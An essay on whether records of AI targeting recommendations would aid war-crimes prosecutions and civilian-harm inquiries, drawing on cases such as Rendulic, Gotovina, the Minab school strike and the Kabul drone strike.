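The Pentagon does not appear to have published any account of how it analyses logs from targeting software in use. The closest official document is a joint evaluation of Maven by two inspectors general in February 2026. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the part of Maven that analyses imagery, had made significant progress in bringing it into use but had no formal process for setting priorities and standards for Maven's AI capabilities, according to the summary in NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The summary mentions neither error rates nor logs. The full report, Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, and the same office's *Evaluation of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2019) are both classified,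 so the inspectors may have examined such data without publishing the results.

The NGA has a procedure for accrediting models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency had written evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a summary of a model's properties, and had accredited two models, one of them in Maven. This is better evidence of official checking than a supplier's brochure, but an accredited model can still get worse in the field.

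There is also reason to doubt that such a hidden programme is far advanced. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, quotes a finding by the research institute RAND that the US military lacked structures for "analyzing and monitoring civilian-harm trends over time". A force that didn't track harm over time would struggle to connect that harm with a change of software.

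Some of the data needed probably exists already. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that users of their targeting application can confirm or reject the AI's detections of civilians. If the system stored each choice with the model version and the image, the Air Force could build a table like the one for versions A and B. But the engineers were demonstrating their own product at a trade exhibition, and the magazine doesn't report what happens to those choices afterwards. A contract could require the supplier to hand over the complete log so that the military's own analysts or an inspector could draw the sample.

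## Would the records help prosecute or defend a war-crimes case?

A criminal court has to decide what one person did and knew, and the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. If a review of the logs showed that a detector is wrong 12 percent of the time, that figure would not establish whether the analyst who approved the invented building was guilty. Such a case could come before a court-martial, a civilian court at home or abroad, or the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the ICC, is the most convenient guide because a companion document lists what the prosecutor must prove for each crime.

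### The elements of an unlawful attack

Three crimes in the Rome Statute matter most for target recommendations: intentionally attacking civilians, intentionally attacking civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. All three apply to wars between states, but only the first applies in this general form to conflicts with armed groups. The prosecutor must also link the attack to an armed conflict, which is rarely disputed after an air strike.

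| What the prosecutor must prove | Useful parts of the record | What else the prosecutor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The accused ordered, approved or carried out the attack | Reviewers, times, actions, mission number | Proof of who was at the terminal; the aircraft's own log |
| The people or place were civilian | Input images, strike result, earlier rejections | Witnesses, remains, later images |
| The accused meant to attack civilians or a civilian object | Output, screenshot, sources opened, reason given | Messages, orders, testimony |
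| For an excessive attack, the accused knew how much harm it would cause | Damage estimate, colleagues' objections | What the commander expected to gain |

The record would be most useful for proving who did what. According to *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025), linking senior people to a crime is often the hardest part of a war-crimes trial, and the proof may depend on documents that the accused's own organisation produced. A record with an entry for each reviewer would connect the analyst's approval to the commander's. But the record would identify only the account used, so the prosecutor would still need a duty roster or a door log to prove who was using analyst 118's login.

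The record is much weaker evidence of what the building was, since most of its fields describe what the software and the reviewers believed.

Wells describes a Ukrainian case in which investigators had to combine several kinds of evidence. In June 2022 a Ukrainian military drone filmed a Russian attack on a couple's car near Izium, after which soldiers threw the injured husband into a ditch. The video proved the act but did not show who was responsible. Investigators then found intercepted calls in which a soldier told his wife and a friend that he had killed a man, in circumstances that matched the video. Information from a prisoner of war helped them identify the speaker as Klim Kerzhaev, a company commander. A Ukrainian court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to fifteen years.

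Intent is the most difficult element in the case of the invented building. An analyst who sincerely believed it was a weapons workshop did not mean to attack a civilian object, however careless the check. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. ICC judges have also generally held that recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is not enough. The 42 seconds would therefore be evidence of carelessness, which is not enough for a war-crimes conviction at the ICC.

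Other courts may set a lower standard. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, whether the analyst had opened last week's image would matter a great deal. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes automation bias, in which people trust a machine despite contrary information, from complacency, in which trust makes them less vigilant. The list of opened sources would help a court tell the two apart. An analyst who looked at laundry on the balconies and approved the strike anyway had seen a sign that civilians might be there, while one who never opened the image may have been unaware of any risk.

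The most incriminating entry might be an earlier rejection. Suppose another analyst had rejected the building on Friday with the note "repair garage, families living upstairs", and the log showed analyst 118 opening this note a minute before approving the strike. Unless 118 had a good reason to think the note was wrong, this would be strong evidence that 118 knew families lived there, and a prosecutor could hardly get it from anywhere else.

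### Lothar Rendulic and the burning of northern Norway

In October 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's German army was retreating from Finland into northern Norway, pursued by Soviet troops. He ordered his units to destroy all the houses in the region and force the inhabitants out. At his trial he argued that this was necessary to hinder a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one. The judges assessed the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and found that he could reasonably have thought the destruction necessary.

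The Rendulic rule protects a commander who makes a mistake only if the mistake was both honest and reasonable, according to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). A commander who fails to check the accuracy of available information acts unreasonably. A court therefore needs to know what information was available, and a decision record can preserve this better than anyone's memory.

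In the case of the invented building, the analyst could have opened the newer image with one click, which makes the mistake look less reasonable. If the network had been down, the same 42 seconds would be easier to defend. The missing date on the old image helps the analyst's defence. The commander, who may have received only a summary with the word "HIGH" and a lawyer's approval, might have a good defence even if the analyst had none.

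The rule also affects how a court should read the file. The damage assessment, which reported dead residents, came after the decision, so it can't prove what anyone knew on Tuesday. Neither can a replay with last week's image, because the analyst never saw its result. The record should therefore let a court view the file exactly as it stood at the moment of approval.

Rendulic's acquittal shows why detailed records matter to prosecutors. Historians in the book that the Lieber Institute article summarises found that he thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. That idea came from Josef Terboven, the Nazi governor of Norway, who had political reasons for it. Hitler approved it on 28 October, and Rendulic passed on the order the next day. At the trial, prosecutors did not ask why his troops were equally destructive in places that faced different threats,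 and the judges accepted his account largely at face value. A dated record of what his staff knew about each district would have made that account much easier to test.

### When is a commander responsible?

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. The prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The records could help prove or disprove each of these by showing who reported to whom, which warnings reached the commander and what the commander did about them.

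The standard of knowledge varies by court and by type of superior. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal required a superior to have had reason to know of the crimes. The ICC's test for military commanders is whether they "should have known". Its test for civilian superiors is harder to meet, because the prosecutor must show that they consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated crimes.

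Under the usual view of command responsibility, a subordinate must have committed a crime. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there was no crime, so the commander can't be held responsible under this doctrine. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to close this gap by treating decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to have the software properly designed, tested and updated. The commander would also have to monitor it and seek out reasonably available information about its faults. The duty to discipline would still apply to people. Scharf and Bazzy would extend these responsibilities to operators, procurement officers and developers.

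Lavender, an AI targeting system, reportedly had an error rate of up to 10 percent when the Israeli army put it into wide use. The Israeli military disputes much of the reporting on how it used the system. In late 2023, the army struck Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom it had roughly located with an AI tool that analysed his phone calls. Officers approved the strike despite warnings inside the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. A record of those warnings and who received them would be valuable evidence. But the software had apparently located the right man, so the legal question is whether the expected civilian harm was excessive, and a prosecutor could pursue that without treating the software as a commander's subordinate.

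The known error rate is a more interesting case. Suppose a tenth of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors. The chance that at least one of *n* strikes hits the wrong target is

1 − 0.9^*n*,

which is 65 percent for ten strikes and 96 percent for thirty. A commander who knows the rate can thus be nearly certain that some strike will go wrong, while believing of each one that the target is probably lawful. Prosecutors charge particular attacks, so this kind of statistical knowledge may not be enough. Human analysts also make errors at a rate that a commander can estimate, and nobody concludes from this that every air campaign is a crime.

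Three years before Scharf and Bazzy, Spadaro argued against treating machines as subordinates. She was writing about autonomous weapons, but most of her argument applies here. Effective control means the ability to prevent and punish crimes, and a commander can't punish software or send it to court. A machine also can't form the intent that makes an act a crime. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) had argued that the outward act could be enough, comparing the machine to a soldier who has an excuse such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional among people, whereas no machine can ever have a guilty mind.

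Her objections seem even stronger for decision-support tools, because a tool that only recommends a building as a target is less like a soldier than a weapon that attacks the building is. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack technical expertise, which makes it harder to show what they should have known about a system.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the people behind the software as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had supplied weapons for an attack on a village. The judges convicted him under a provision that covers anyone who helps a group with a common criminal purpose, if the helper shares that purpose or knows that the group intends to commit the crime. The comparison is strained, because engineers who supply a flawed detector to an army trying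 to find weapons workshops don't know of any plan to attack civilians.

The records would still be useful under the existing doctrine, which Spadaro accepts for crimes by human operators and developers. Suppose that in one month three analysts reported colleagues for approving buildings they knew were garages, and the log showed that the commander had opened all three reports and done nothing. That would be strong evidence of knowledge and inaction. If the reports had described detector errors, they would establish a serious command failure but perhaps no crime. Just Security says that harm involving AI may more often come from collective failures, such as poor training and testing, than from one person's misconduct, and recommends also looking at state responsibility.

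A commander could use the same log in defence. If it showed that the commander had raised the threshold back to 0.90 and ordered a second review of every garage, prosecutors would find it harder to argue that the measures were inadequate. Whether a commander's measures were adequate can decide a case. In 2018, ICC appeals judges overturned the court's first conviction for command responsibility, that of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, largely because they found that the trial judges had misjudged what he could reasonably have done.

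### What civil courts do about lost data

In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an American civil suit against a bank for sex discrimination, a federal judge held in 2003 that a party must suspend routine deletion and impose a legal hold once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit. Bank employees had deleted relevant emails, and the judge decided to tell the jury that it could infer the lost messages would have hurt the bank's case, which lawyers call an adverse inference. The jury awarded the plaintiff about $29 million.

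Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has limited this remedy for electronic data since 2015. A judge now has to ask:

1. Should the party have preserved the data because it anticipated a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Can the other side get the data from somewhere else?
4. If not, did the loss harm the other side? The judge may then order measures that are no greater than necessary to cure the harm.
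5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then may the judge presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

The rule is a sensible model for distinguishing carelessness from concealment, but it would do little for the families in the hypothetical building. It covers data that was once stored, so it doesn't help if nobody saved what was on the analyst's screen. It also applies only when a lawsuit is expected, and American law bars most claims against the government over combat or injuries abroad. A unit that deleted its logs after 90 days could therefore plausibly say it hadn't expected a lawsuit.

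Adverse inferences are also hard to reconcile with a criminal trial, because the person on trial may be an analyst who played no part when the army deleted the log. The Rome Statute gives the accused the right not to bear the burden of proof, so a court could hardly presume an analyst guilty because the army had lost a record. An inference against someone who had personally destroyed the evidence would be easier to justify.

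Lost records can hurt the defence as well. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the police's failure to preserve potentially useful evidence does not make a trial unfair unless they acted in bad faith. A DNA test in 2000 showed that the defendant, Larry Youngblood, was innocent. US courts-martial give the accused more protection. If lost evidence is essential to a fair trial and has no adequate substitute, the judge must try to obtain it or halt the case, unless the accused was at fault for the loss. In *United States v. Simmermacher* (2015), the highest US military court held that a judge should have halted a drug charge because the government had destroyed the urine sample. A missing log could therefore end the prosecution of a guilty reviewer, so military prosecutors also have a reason to want a retention rule.

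### When to stop deletion, and how long to keep the rest

Since a lawsuit is a poor trigger, a rule for targeting data should name events that start a hold automatically:

- a report from any source that a strike killed or injured civilians or damaged a protected site
- a damage assessment that found something other than the expected target
- a formal objection to the strike from a reviewer or a member of the crew
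- a request from a court, an inspector or a legislative committee

The hold on deleting records should begin with the allegation, before anyone decides whether it is credible, because the records may be needed to make that decision. Most false allegations would only require some extra storage. Relatives are likely to know the place and date of a strike but not the record number, so the hold could cover every recommendation within a kilometre during the previous month, including the rejected ones. It should also cover the model version, the supplier's logs and the encryption keys. Somebody outside the unit should decide when to lift it.

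Routine retention periods must be long enough that records still exist when someone makes an allegation. The Rome Statute sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, and requests for records can come many years after the events. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal began asking Croatia in November 2006 for military documents from August 1995, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. A ten-year retention period for those documents would have expired in August 2005.

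It would be reasonable to keep all decision records for at least fifteen years, and never to delete those for strikes in which civilians reportedly died. At 1.8 TB a year, fifteen years of basic records would take up 27 TB. The hour of video for each strike would add about 615 TB, but only if the military carried out fifty strikes a day for the whole period. As with keeping rejected recommendations, privacy is a stronger objection than the cost of storage.

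A preserved file also needs a chain of custody, a record of who held it and what they did to it. The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020, sets standards for investigators who collect videos and posts from the internet. It advises them to note who collected an item, when and from where, to calculate its hash, and to keep an untouched original apart from the working copy. An inspector who copies targeting logs could follow the same steps. The inspector would also have an advantage over most people who gather evidence in war, because a targeting system can document its own files from the moment it creates them. Wells explains that soldiers may have only five to ten minutes at a site and often fail to record exactly where they found an object.

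### Getting the record into evidence

**Authentication.** The prosecutor must first show that the file is what it appears to be. A witness who runs the system can explain how it creates and stores records, and a hash chain can help show that nobody has changed them since. Since 2017, US federal courts have accepted a qualified person's written certificate for many computer-generated records, and for copies checked by hash, unless the other side mounts a successful challenge. ICC judges weigh how relevant and convincing the evidence is against any unfairness to the accused, without a fixed checklist.

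How much proof of the software's reliability a court needs depends on what a party is using the output to prove. If it is used to show what the analyst saw, the score of 0.87 can be completely wrong and still be good evidence, because it only has to match the number on the screen. But if the defence offers the score to prove that the building was a workshop, the court has to know how often the software is right. That requires test results from similar conditions, and the calibration data would be at least as important as the score.

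Wells discusses a proposal by Makayla Beitler and Eric Talbot Jensen to call a separate expert for each system in a chain of military software. Nobody has tried this yet. For the invented building, it could mean one witness for the detector and another for the ranking model. Wells also cites Paul Grimm, a former US judge, and Maura Grossman, who argue that a judge need not understand every detail of an AI system if the party relying on it can explain how developers built, trained and especially tested it. Some courts may reject unfamiliar evidence, and others may trust a machine's output more than it deserves, as reviewers do.

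The prosecution has to disclose evidence that might help the accused. For analyst 118, this would include the lowered threshold, the undated image and any reports of similar errors by detector 5.2. The defence might also want records of other analysts' approvals to show that a 42-second approval was normal on that shift. The supplier may object to disclosing test data because they are a trade secret, and the army may object on grounds of military secrecy.

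An unresolved conflict of this kind can stop a trial. In 2008 ICC judges suspended the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, because the prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents in confidence, many from the United Nations, and could not show them to the defence or even to the judges. The trial went ahead only after the providers agreed to disclosure. Wells expects armies to become more protective of their data, since an enemy might use even a small detail to work out how a targeting system reaches its conclusions. He is mainly concerned with evidence that soldiers gather about other people's crimes, but an army has even less reason to share records of its own conduct.

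### The missing artillery logs

In August 1995 the Croatian army recaptured the Krajina, a region Serb rebels had held since 1991, in Operation Storm. The Yugoslavia tribunal tried General Ante Gotovina and two other generals, partly over the shelling of Knin and three other towns. To prove the shelling was unlawful, the prosecutors needed to know what the gunners had been aiming at. They wanted about 370 military and 200 police documents. SENSE reported that some of these contained detailed lists of artillery targets.

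In June 2008 the prosecutors asked the judges to order Croatia to produce the documents. That September the judges told Croatia to widen its search and report what it could about the chain of custody. By June 2010 Croatia had filed eighteen reports, and the two sides were still arguing over whether many of the artillery documents had ever existed, including 23 that the prosecution considered "key", according to ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution's Application for an Order Pursuant to Rule 54 bis* (2010). The chief prosecutor, Serge Brammertz, suspected that people had deliberately removed or hidden documents, according to IWPR's *Brammertz Suspects Operation Storm Documents "Hidden"*. Croatia had a strong incentive to find them, because its talks on joining the European Union depended on a good assessment of its cooperation with the tribunal. In July 2010 the judges refused to issue the order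 because they could not be certain enough that the documents still existed, according to tportal's *Subpoena rejected* (2010).

Without the target lists, the trial judges inferred what the gunners had aimed at from where the shells had landed. The ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* reproduces their reasoning. They assumed the gunners had aimed at a legitimate target if a shell fell within 200 metres of it, and treated every impact further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In April 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and General Mladen Markač to 18. In November 2012 the appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judgment cited no evidence for it, and a majority acquitted both men.

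The defence also wanted records. SENSE reported that during the appeal, Gotovina's lawyers argued that the missing logs could prove the army had shelled only military targets. The trial judges had earlier refused to issue an order against the European Union over a log-book kept by its monitors in Knin. The missing logs might have led to Gotovina's conviction or spared him almost seven years in custody. A dated list giving the reason for each target would have been far better evidence than a distance the judges could not justify.

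### If the state refuses

The tribunal had dealt with state secrets in an earlier dispute with Croatia over the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. Wells cites the 1997 appeal decision as recognising a principle similar to state-secrets privilege. But the judges held that the tribunal could order a state to produce documents despite the state's security concerns, and could protect sensitive papers by reading them in private. If the state still refused, the tribunal could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council.

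In 2000 the trial judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years. A new Croatian government then opened archives that its predecessor had kept closed, and his lawyers submitted fresh evidence. In 2004 the appeal judges overturned most of the convictions and cut the sentence to nine years. Secrecy had probably harmed Blaškić more than it had protected him.

States have more protection at the ICC. Under Article 72 of the Rome Statute, a state that objects to disclosure on national security grounds must seek a compromise with the court, such as a narrower request, a summary, a redacted copy or a closed hearing. If the state holds the record and still refuses, the judges can't compel it to hand the record over. If the state has breached its obligations, they can report it to the ICC's members, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the case. They may also draw an inference about the disputed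 fact. An inference in favour of the accused is easy to defend, but it would be unfair to draw one against an analyst who has no control over the ministry's archive.

Article 73 separately protects information that one state received from another in confidence, so a European ally that held a copy of an American targeting log would need American consent to release it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the ICC and normally have no duty to cooperate with it.

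Reporting a state for withholding records may achieve very little. The ICC's prosecutor asked Kenya for financial and telephone records in the case against its president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and withdrew the charges in December 2014 for lack of evidence. Only after the case was over did the judges find that Kenya had failed to cooperate and report it to the court's other member states.

In US courts, the Classified Information Procedures Act allows the government to offer the defence a summary in place of a secret document. If the judge finds the summary inadequate and the government still won't disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge. Dismissal protects the accused from an unfair trial, but it also means a government could end the prosecution of its own officer by insisting on secrecy.

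A recordkeeping duty would make it much harder for a state to claim that a record never existed, though it would not force the state to hand the record over. The prosecutors in *Gotovina* failed on the question of whether the records existed. If the law required a record of every recommendation and an outside body held the log's hash, judges could ask for the file on building 4471 from Tuesday at 14:06 with good reason to believe that it had existed. The state would then have to produce the file, admit that it had broken its own rule, or openly refuse. Deleting the file would also be riskier for the officer responsible, because destroying evidence to obstruct a case is a crime under both the Rome Statute and American law.

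If a copy leaked, a court could use the hash to check, without the state's help, whether it was genuine. A government may also eventually release records that an earlier one withheld, as Croatia did in the Blaškić case, provided nobody has deleted them.

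## Would the records help inquiries into civilian harm?

An inquiry into civilian harm examines whether a strike killed or injured civilians, why that happened, and what the military owes the people it harmed. It can do this without finding anyone guilty. A court trying analyst 118 would concentrate on what the analyst knew on Tuesday at 14:06. An inquiry into the invented building would look just as closely at why the screen showed no date for the old image, and it could recommend help for the families even if everyone involved had acted in good faith.

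The reason for a mistake can still affect what families receive. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that a government that has violated the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. If a strike was lawful, the United States may offer condolence payments, which are voluntary and are not an admission of liability. From 2020, Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments. Relatives can't tell whether to ask for reparation or a condolence payment unless they can find out what the attackers knew.

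### How the Pentagon assesses a report

In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, a department-wide policy on civilian harm. Under it, commands consider reports from any source, including relatives, journalists and aid groups. Staff check whether US forces were operating at that place and time. If so, they gather video, intelligence and outside evidence, and decide whether the operation more likely than not harmed civilians, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. The commander can then order an investigation into the causes and choose a response, such as an acknowledgement, a payment or a change in procedure.

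Attempts to match reports of civilian harm to strikes have often gone wrong. In 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published a study of more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of such allegations from the air war against Islamic State. The military had accepted 216 of the allegations. Khan found that staff had dismissed some of the others because they saw no matching strike in their logs, although the logs were incomplete. A decision record with a mission number, coordinates and a time would make that search quick and much harder to get wrong.

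The procedure also needs people to carry it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the size of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Wes Bryant, who had led the center's work on harm assessments, said the cut stopped it from updating the no-strike lists, which its staff already knew were out of date. The news agency gave no figures for the remaining staff or budget. The 2023 instruction was still among the Pentagon's current policies in June 2026. Congress has also written the center into law, so the secretary can't abolish it alone, but he can leave it with too few people to do much.

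Rachel VanLandingham, a former senior legal adviser at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said the handling of the Minab school strike "strikingly departs from the standard response", The Jerusalem Post reports.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. Missiles hit the school at about 11:20 a.m., while many children were still waiting.

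Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. In April the local prosecutor reduced the figure to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), in an assessment it updated in October, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, and has identified them all by name. Its researchers looked for independent sources for the names on the official list and rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents. The remaining disagreement is small, given that about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first.

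Much less is certain about how the school became a target. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, according to The New York Times (2026). Two people familiar with the strike gave the Washington Post different accounts, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in March. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. The other said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but was unsure whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it.

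The military apparently had better information in its own files. In a July letter to Hegseth (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), 25 senators cited press reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Amnesty International (2026) published a satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows the walled-off school with people in front of it.

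The Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed alerts telling users to verify outdated intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Cohen's sources are anonymous, as are nearly all the sources for what the target file contained, so outsiders can't check these accounts against each other.

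### Did AI choose the school?

Nobody has established publicly whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the school had been on an AI-generated target list. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a strongly partisan account, says Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

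Maven runs Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, but Anthropic can't settle the matter either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company has no access and doesn't know exactly how the military used its models, according to The Next Web (2026).

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A person might have entered the wrong label years ago, and software might later have ranked the building among the targets for the first day. The original error would then be human, but the software would still have recommended the school as a target to reviewers. Staff might instead have trusted an AI tool to check old entries, or the building might have gone from the database to the strike list without any AI. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and a log of the software's output would show which of them happened.

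### Which fields would settle which dispute

| Disputed fact | Public accounts | Useful part of the record |
|---|---|---|
| What the file called the building | A military target, perhaps a factory or an arms depot | Label; target folder |
| Whether software proposed or ranked it | Conflicting | Model version, output and score, or an explicit "none" |
| How old the evidence was | Years out of date | Inputs and dates; newer images available |
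| Who bypassed the warnings | Senior commanders, unnamed | Screen, reviewer, action and reason |
| Who knew about the 2019 remark | It did not reach the people who developed the target | Earlier reviews of the same place |
| How many missiles hit the school | At least two; an Iranian spokesman said three | Strike record, with aim points |
| How many people died | 156 to 168 | None |

A military should create a record for every target it strikes and enter "none" as the software output for targets that people proposed without software. Otherwise, a missing output could mean either that no software was involved or that somebody lost the log.

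The record would have to show whether a commander dismissed a single alert about a school or switched off a whole class of alerts for, say, a thousand targets. In the second case, the commander may never have seen the school's entry, and an inquiry should examine the order to switch off the alerts, the time pressure behind it and the number of other targets it affected. Each target's record should link to that order, so that readers don't assume somebody considered each warning separately.

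Decision records can miss information such as the 2019 remark. They can store what the targeting system showed a reviewer, but the analyst wrote the remark in a different tool, so even a complete file for the school might not have included it. An inquiry could discover the gap only by searching the other databases for the same coordinates. In a letter (Senator Kaine's office, 2026), Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth how analysts can report concerns about a target and what review follows. Procedures for reporting and reviewing concerns would probably have done more to protect the children in Minab than a better log.

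Records could also test the most serious finding so far, made in September by a United Nations fact-finding mission, that there are reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed a war crime at the school. The mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also found that US forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

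The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States "acted wilfully", a term the mission uses to include recklessness. Whether any individual was aware of the risk depends largely on who saw the warnings and what information they contained about this building. The targeting records might strengthen or weaken the finding, so by keeping them secret the Pentagon may also be withholding evidence in its own favour.

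### An investigation that stays closed

Cohen reports that within a week, Central Command analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which indicated that a US strike had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation had replaced this stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Another source told him that they could have.

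A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted the findings in April. On 19 May a US commander said the inquiry was complex and nearing its conclusion, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported. In late June President Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States had carried out the strike. In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections in early November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published anything since the elections.

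Part of the delay may be justified, since the official who spoke to Cohen said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews. Commanders still planning strikes could have learned from those interviews. A shared log with confidential interviews, modeled on the Air Force's two crash boards, would have avoided much of this, because the intelligence agency could have studied the images, labels and warnings in March without seeing the interviews.

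### Ten deaths in Kabul

The Pentagon admitted an earlier mistake much faster, but only after journalists had refuted its account. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and destroyed it in a courtyard. Officials said the strike had prevented an attack on the airport, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous".

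The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. New York Times reporters interviewed his colleagues and relatives and obtained security camera footage from his office. It showed him and a colleague filling containers with water. The military may have mistaken these containers for packages of explosives. The newspaper published its findings on 10 September. A week later, 19 days after the strike, the Pentagon acknowledged that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

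The Air Force's inspector general then reviewed the strike with access to the drone video and the people involved. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of law. He found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, although he thought someone could easily have missed the child at the time. Documents that the New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit showed that within minutes of the explosion, analysts had suspected civilian deaths.

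Target-recommending software seems to have played no part in the mistake, but the case is still a useful test of what records can do. The military had evidence against its own account while its leaders were defending the strike in public, so better recordkeeping would not have been enough to correct them. The footage of the water containers came from an aid office's camera, so no military log would include it. The internal records could explain why the drone crew had misread an ordinary working day, once someone outside the crew's chain of command examined them.

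An inquiry should therefore let outsiders add evidence to the file, with a note of who supplied it and when. For the invented building, they might add a tenancy agreement or a mechanic's photographs of the garage. Staff would have to keep this evidence separate from the original record so that nobody later assumed the analyst had seen it.

### Lost footage and a wiped server

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside detonated and wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. Later that month the Dutch defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes. The government acknowledged responsibility only in November 2019, after two Dutch news organisations had identified the Netherlands as the country behind the attack.

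An independent commission on Hawija, led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence and lacked the information to judge the risk for itself. A Dutch officer could veto each target, but the Americans had prepared the file. With AI recommendations, an ally might have even less information if it received a label and a score without the images behind them. Every country that drops the bombs should get its own copy of the decision record, including the inputs, before it approves the target.

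The Dutch defence ministry told the commission that the F-16s' video of the attack no longer existed. After the report came out, the ministry found a copy. An automatic register of where each file and its duplicates are stored would have let the commission watch the video before it drew its conclusions. The ministry's mistake also gives inquiries a reason to search the servers themselves when they are told that a file no longer exists.

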